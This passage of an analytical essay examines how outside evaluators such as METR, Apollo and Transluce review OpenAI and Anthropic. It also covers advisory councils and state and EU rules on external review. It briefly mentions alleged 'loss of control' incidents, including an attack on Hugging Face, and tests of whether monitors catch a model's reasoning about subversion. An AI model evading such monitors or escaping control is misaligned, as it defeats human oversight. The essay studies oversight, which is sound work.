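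METR's case is the easiest to judge, because METR had published what it wanted. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but the agreement covers only the largest training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Within that run, METR can decide what to look for and change direction as it learns more. It has access to samples of the model at different stages, records of the model's behaviour, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. The largest run is a sensible place to start, since it may well produce the most capable model. But the agreement does not allow METR to follow a problem into other runs or include the broad study of past incidents that METR had asked for.

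That omission matters because the number of incidents is in dispute. California sued OpenAI the same week, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An outside researcher with access to the records could help establish how serious the incidents were and whether they shared causes.

None of the four assignments involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. In its September document, OpenAI had invited assessors to do part of that job by asking whether a team had followed the conditions of a safety case. Such checks may come in a later phase. METR is already allowed to assess Anthropic's practices.

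### The complaint that OpenAI promised more

Many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees properly. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx says conversations with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots".

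Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the assessors' teams. It can also withhold information from Apollo on the grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The three dismissed researchers believe that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. Balesni recalls that during his last week at OpenAI, he watched outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

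OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and pointed to the process for confirming what they learn informally. Ahmad wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing the key safety claims.

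Anthropic also says that nobody has settled how much access evaluators should have, how they should report or who should pay them. But this lack of standards doesn't explain the gap between Altman's promise and the agreements, because he could have promised less, and by November OpenAI had Anthropic's terms as a model.

A better defence is that AI companies worry about evaluators carrying secrets to their rivals. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its staff could learn things at one that would be valuable to the other, even if they never intended to pass them on. Anthropic accepted that risk, though, and dealt with it partly by restricting what METR may publish. OpenAI relied more on restricting what the assessors may see. Restricting publication still lets METR use sensitive information to reach its conclusion, even if readers never see it, whereas restricting access means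 METR may reach the wrong conclusion without knowing what it missed.

Slack access would show outside assessors what employees believe, but the assessors would still have to find out whether those beliefs are right. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them with little thought and one person's speed is not the same as the company's.

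Some critics also welcome the agreements as a beginning. Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thinks the four collaborations are reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step. thezvi praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this. Apollo's assignment is a large improvement on the Hugging Face investigation. Six people working full time for four months would amount to roughly 500 working days, compared with at most 18 on site in the summer.

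### Whether the findings reach the strategy

None of the outside researchers is assigned to judge whether a company's safety framework is a good plan or whether its roadmap has the right goals. METR's assignment at Anthropic comes closest, because it covers the company's approach to managing risk. Otherwise, the researchers can affect strategy mainly by finding that something the plan relies on is false.

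Outside researchers could influence OpenAI through its safety cases. Suppose the company justified using a model internally partly on the grounds that it could detect any reasoning about subversion. If Apollo showed that it could not, that part of the justification would fail. If OpenAI took its own safety case seriously, it would have to respond, but it could still choose whether to improve its monitoring, restrict the model or argue that its other safeguards were enough.

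Transluce may get closer to such decisions in 2027. OpenAI and Transluce intend the second assessment to cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. If Transluce found that poor results seldom delayed a release, it would be criticizing OpenAI's strategy as well as its tests. The plan depends on OpenAI following through.

The most advanced case so far is METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic. The study was not part of the embedding arrangement, but METR had similar access, including data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had begun the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

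METR asked whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Both questions matter for the RSP, whose threshold for automated research depends on a doubling of the rate of progress. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI use, also with great uncertainty.

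The threshold's wording matters because these figures are close to it. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have multiplied the rate by about 1.8 (1 + 0.8 × 1), just short of the threshold. The same calculation gives 1.24 for the lowest estimate of the acceleration and 2.6 for the highest. Anthropic's answer could therefore depend on which measure of progress it uses and whether it counts the whole acceleration or only the part due to AI. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

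Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave her own view of her colleagues' report, which was that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its RSP. If Anthropic agreed, that could have consequences, including a mandatory outside review if the company kept too much of its next risk report private. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic's own analysis would cover where it stood against the policy, and that the company would also announce new steps to strengthen safety and security. He did not say that METR's findings had prompted those steps, and Anthropic may have planned them already.

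An outsider who had read only the RSP could have questioned the threshold but could not have shown that Anthropic might have reached it. In this respect, access gave METR more influence than commenting on a draft would have. But Anthropic still decides whether it has reached the threshold, so METR can make a convenient conclusion harder to defend but cannot overrule it.

Redactions weaken that pressure. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers must trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal. McCandlish accepted that "we redacted a lot", but said that describing exactly what drives the acceleration would help competitors go faster and so increase the danger. His reason is plausible, but it applies to the evidence a critic would need to challenge Anthropic's analysis. The new terms for METR's embedded team should make such extensive redactions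 harder, but much will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets categories like model architecture when METR next finds something commercially sensitive.

Researchers inside the company may also influence a plan through ordinary conversation. A METR researcher who works near Anthropic's risk team can mention that a goal in the roadmap seems badly chosen, and someone may change it before the next version. That could be more effective than any report, but the public would have no record to examine, and both sides might forget whose idea it was.

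On 19 October, Anthropic added a goal to its roadmap to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators. The proposal should cover who pays evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence, and it should draw on the company's experience of working with them. A second new goal is to publish a policy framework for targeting the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, although Anthropic may instead publish its reasons for not proposing one. METR's findings could be useful for both goals, but it is not clear that they prompted either. Anthropic set the goals more than two weeks before METR published its report, though METR had been working inside the company since August.

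In the policy proposal, Anthropic will write the first draft of rules for the evaluators who examine it. METR and the other evaluators could publish their own version, as METR did with its alignment assessment in October, so that legislators could compare the two.

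## What makes a developer act on advice it does not want?

An outside researcher can find a flaw in a company's plan, but the company usually decides whether to fix it. Easy fixes seldom cause trouble. Advice is harder to accept when following it would mean dropping a product, missing a release date or giving up some freedom. Reputation, staff opinion, a body with formal power, competition and the law can all push a company to accept such advice, though none does so reliably. Much of the evidence on reputation and staff opinion comes from two advisory councils, one at OpenAI and one at Google.

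### OpenAI's well-being council and "adult mode"

In October 2025, OpenAI set up a council of experts in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and child development to meet regularly and advise on how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) explicitly limits the council's role: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

Hours later, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversation to adults. He had not told his employees beforehand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers* and based mostly on unnamed sources, says council members then expressed strong reservations and OpenAI told them it was going ahead anyway.

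At a meeting in January 2026, the members objected unanimously. They warned that minors would find ways to access AI erotica and that it could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", pointing to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

OpenAI's own tests supported the warning about minors. Its system for guessing users' ages had at one point classified 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million would have got through. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that no such system could be foolproof. It also said it trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and would monitor the feature's long-term effects.

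In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode, saying other products had priority, but it still intended to release the feature. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely. It said it would first study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment.

The council got the result it wanted about two months after the meeting, but its advice probably was not the main cause. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists several other causes. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers found hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project suited OpenAI's mission, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The article suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. heise online's *OpenAI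 also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* also emphasises investors and internal resistance. Both articles relay the same Financial Times report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

OpenAI took advice from the same experts more readily when it already wanted to build something. Before forming the council, it asked some future members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. OpenAI says their answers affected the tone of those messages. A month after the January meeting, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it said it was working closely with council experts on a trusted-contact feature for adults. The members had much more influence over how OpenAI built a feature than over whether the feature should exist.

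### Google's council of 2019

Google's standing council was even shorter-lived. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), the company named eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to consider problems such as facial recognition. It planned to publish a report on their discussions. MIT Technology Review wrote in *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) that Google hoped to avoid press scandals, employee protests and legal trouble.

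Employees protested against the council within days. According to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019), nearly 2,500 Google employees and more than 300 outsiders signed a petition asking Google to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation. Google instead ended the whole council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

The council never met, so nobody knows whether Google would have accepted unwelcome advice from it. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher and one of its eight members, wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that Google wanted them to spend a full day "stress testing" its internally written face recognition policy. They would have had no executive control. Bryson thought Google had chosen people who would criticise it forcefully, and that the public would be less safe because Google would keep a policy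 that nobody outside the company had tested. She had an interest in defending the council, but she was one of the few people who knew what Google had asked it to do.

### Reputation and staff opinion

Reputation can change a company's mind only if people learn that it rejected good advice. OpenAI had already postponed adult mode when its council's objections became public in March, and it shelved the mode later. The publicity may have contributed to the shelving. It cannot explain the postponement, though OpenAI may have feared that the objections would come out.

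The subject also made the objections easy to report. Most parents can immediately see why erotic chats with children would be dangerous. METR complained that an Anthropic survey could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. That complaint concerned a potentially greater danger, but few customers would stop using Claude because of it. Concern for its reputation therefore gives a developer little reason to change the technical parts of its safety framework. A company can also protect its reputation by getting rid of the advisers, as Google did.

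Employees have two advantages over outsiders: they often hear of a plan earlier, and the company needs them to carry it out. In 2024, when OpenAI had no outside council, some of its employees and executives proposed a range of pornographic products, according to the Journal's report. Others objected that the company was already struggling to protect users' mental health, and the proposals came to nothing.

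But employees disagree. Some at OpenAI worried that blocking erotica for adults relied on the same reasoning people had once used to ban LGBT content. At Google, employees used their influence against a source of outside advice. Staff pressure also fails when executives announce a decision without telling anyone first, or when employees fear for their jobs, as some at OpenAI may after the dismissals of October 2026.

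Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and requires the company to protect them from retaliation. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. But the policy does not require Anthropic to accept advisers' suggestions, so an employee who thinks the company was wrong to reject one has no breach to report.

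### A body with formal power

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has some powers that the councils at OpenAI and Google lacked. Since April 2026, its trustees have been able to approve external reviewers and request reviews. They can also decide that the public version of a risk report leaves out too much, which makes a review compulsory if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. However, Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

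The trustees can therefore obtain advice that management does not want. They usually cannot make management follow it, except when the company's case depends heavily on marginal risk and so needs their approval. A review the trustees request may also be private, in which case the public could not press management to act on it.

The board could also weaken or remove these powers, because they are set out in the RSP, which it can amend after consulting the trustees but without their consent. The trustees' power to elect directors gives some protection against this. However, the trustees' powers have little effect if they don't use them, and they had not requested a review of the August 2026 risk report by the time it was published.

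### Competition

Competition usually makes unwelcome advice harder to accept. When OpenAI was planning adult mode, its lead over rivals had shrunk and it was losing money. xAI's Grok already had a sexualised avatar, and Meta allowed romantic role play with its chatbot. Altman had suggested that explicit content would bring growth and revenue. An adviser who told OpenAI to abandon the idea was asking it to leave customers who wanted such content to its rivals.

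OpenAI abandoned it anyway, partly because investors came to think the revenue would be small. The Next Web notes that a connection with pornography could also have put off business customers. Commercial pressure then supported the advice. It is much less likely to support advice to delay a company's most capable model, which could be worth far more than erotic chat.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its RSP commits it to following its own recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, but it expects that it will often lack the information to tell. Independent reviewers working at several companies could supply some of that information, so better outside review might make it easier for all of them to accept advice that could put them at a disadvantage.

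### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework. Its main section, published by Public.Law as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. When the company releases a model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. But the section does not require the company to involve outside evaluators or to ask for comments on the framework.

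A company that materially changes its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This helps critics, since a company that weakens a promise has to explain why, but the explanation does not have to mention any advice the company received against the change.

An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees with that description but argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is not enough.

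Under SB 315, which Illinois adopted in July 2026, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have an independent third party audit it every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws have no similar requirement.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The company may make them read the material on its premises and restrict their notes. The auditors must report whether the company substantially complied with the law, explain any important deviations, and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

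The audit mostly checks whether a company followed its plan, rather than whether the plan was good. Suppose the plan promises one test a year of whether a model can help with biological weapons. An auditor could find that the company skipped the test or ran it without the controls it described, but the statute gives the auditor no ground to fail the company because one test a year is too few. Auditors may recommend improvements, but only to how the company ensures compliance.

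The European Union's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, has more influence over a developer's safety plan because it specifies some of the risks that companies must assess. Its safety chapter also requires companies that sign it to undergo external evaluation. An evaluator can undermine the reasoning behind a plan by finding that a model is more dangerous than its developer assumed, but the developer still writes the plan.

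| Rule | Required outside input | What the rule reaches |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None, but the company must describe any use of third parties | Disclosure and observance; for the plan itself, only the subjects it must address |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign | External evaluation | Disclosure and observance; the plan itself through the risks the company must assess |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An annual independent audit from 2028 | Disclosure and observance, both checked by the auditor; for the plan itself, only the subjects it must address |

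Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's law, and the fines are small. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue. A company may worry more about the published audit than the fine, in which case the law works mainly by putting the company's reputation at risk.

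Laws of this kind may even discourage companies from accepting advice. Once a company must legally follow its framework, each stricter promise it adds is another legal obligation it could breach. An adviser who suggests testing models every month instead of every six months is then asking the company to accept legal risk as well as extra work. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from the RSP, so a stricter rule that an adviser gets into the RSP may not be legally enforceable.

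### How to pay reviewers without controlling them

Advisers may depend on a company for money, access to its models or future work. Anthropic's RSP is fairly strict about money. It bars the reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and everyone above them in the organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The policy does not exclude friends, which matters in a field as small as AI safety.

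To encourage candour, the RSP also warns against choosing teams that rely "entirely" on continued work with AI developers for their income and standing. That wording is lenient, since it would not cover a group that earned 90% of its income from AI developers. However, reviewers may publish any concern that does not reveal confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

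Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from holding financial interests in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the findings. These rules remove the most direct incentive to write a favorable report, but the auditor can still hope to be hired again. For example, a hypothetical auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes for five more years of work. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing all that work from 10% to 50%, it costs the auditor an expected $2 million (0.4 × $5 million), even though the developer pays this year's fee in full.

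A fixed contract for several years would reduce this problem, at least until the last year. It would be better if all large developers paid into a common fund and an independent body assigned and paid the reviewers. Developers then couldn't reward lenient reviewers or drop harsh ones, though they would have good reason to lobby over who ran the fund. Anthropic's trustees could do part of this job at Anthropic if they chose the reviewers themselves instead of approving management's choice.

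Funding reviewers through charitable donations avoids direct payment from the developer, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Holden Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the organisations that review the company. Public money may also compromise independence, since governments may want a national AI company to succeed or may cut the budget of a reviewer who embarrasses them.

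None of these arrangements solves the problem of access. An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still needs to see its unreleased models, and the developer can allow less access next time. The right of access in Illinois helps because it belongs to the current auditor regardless of the last report's findings, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

### Should outside advice ever be binding?

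People who want binding advice argue that a company has an interest in approving its own plan. OpenAI's adult mode is a good example. The company expected to gain from the feature and initially overrode the unanimous view of experts it had chosen. It changed course when its investors' interests and technical problems also gave it reasons to follow the advice. If the investors had expected large profits, the experts' objections might have made no difference.

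One objection to giving outsiders a veto is that they don't bear responsibility for the result. OpenAI faces at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths, while its council members presumably would not have to pay if it lost them. A member with a veto would also be blamed for a death but get little credit for a feature that adults enjoyed, and so might refuse too often. OpenAI chose the members for their knowledge of mental health, which did not qualify them to decide how much freedom adults should have. The objection is weaker for risks such as biological weapons, where most of the possible victims are neither users nor shareholders, because a company that can pass most of the harm on to the public doesn't bear full responsibility for the outcome either.

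Outsiders may also lack relevant facts. METR dropped three of its objections to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 after the company sent it private information, so if its first review had been binding, Anthropic would have had to make some pointless changes. This problem is manageable if reviewers must do as METR did, sharing a draft and considering the company's answer before they decide. In the case of adult mode, however, the company's internal information supported the advisers. Documents the Journal saw show that OpenAI's staff had also identified compulsive use and emotional over-reliance as risks.

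The worry about leaks is reasonable, and it is mainly a reason to be careful about what advisers see, because an adviser who has seen a secret can leak it with or without a vote. Someone told the Journal about the council's January meeting, though it isn't clear who. That disclosure embarrassed OpenAI but didn't help anyone attack its systems.

Some arrangements would cause serious delays. Google's council would have met four times a year, so a decision that came up just after a meeting could have waited about three months. METR sent Anthropic a draft review of the Opus 4.6 report after two weeks, but even that could be too long if a company had to close a security hole. A binding rule could therefore apply only to decisions that increase risk, such as releasing a more capable model or dropping a safety commitment, and leave the company free to strengthen its safeguards at once.

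Anthropic accepts a form of binding outside judgement in principle. Its RSP says that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic does not offer to submit to such oversight before other developers do. That is consistent with its views on competition, but it also means Anthropic's executives keep the final decision until governments or other companies act. The laws in California and Illinois do not give that decision to any outside body. The European Commission comes closer, because it can enforce the AI Act against companies whether or not they have signed the Code.
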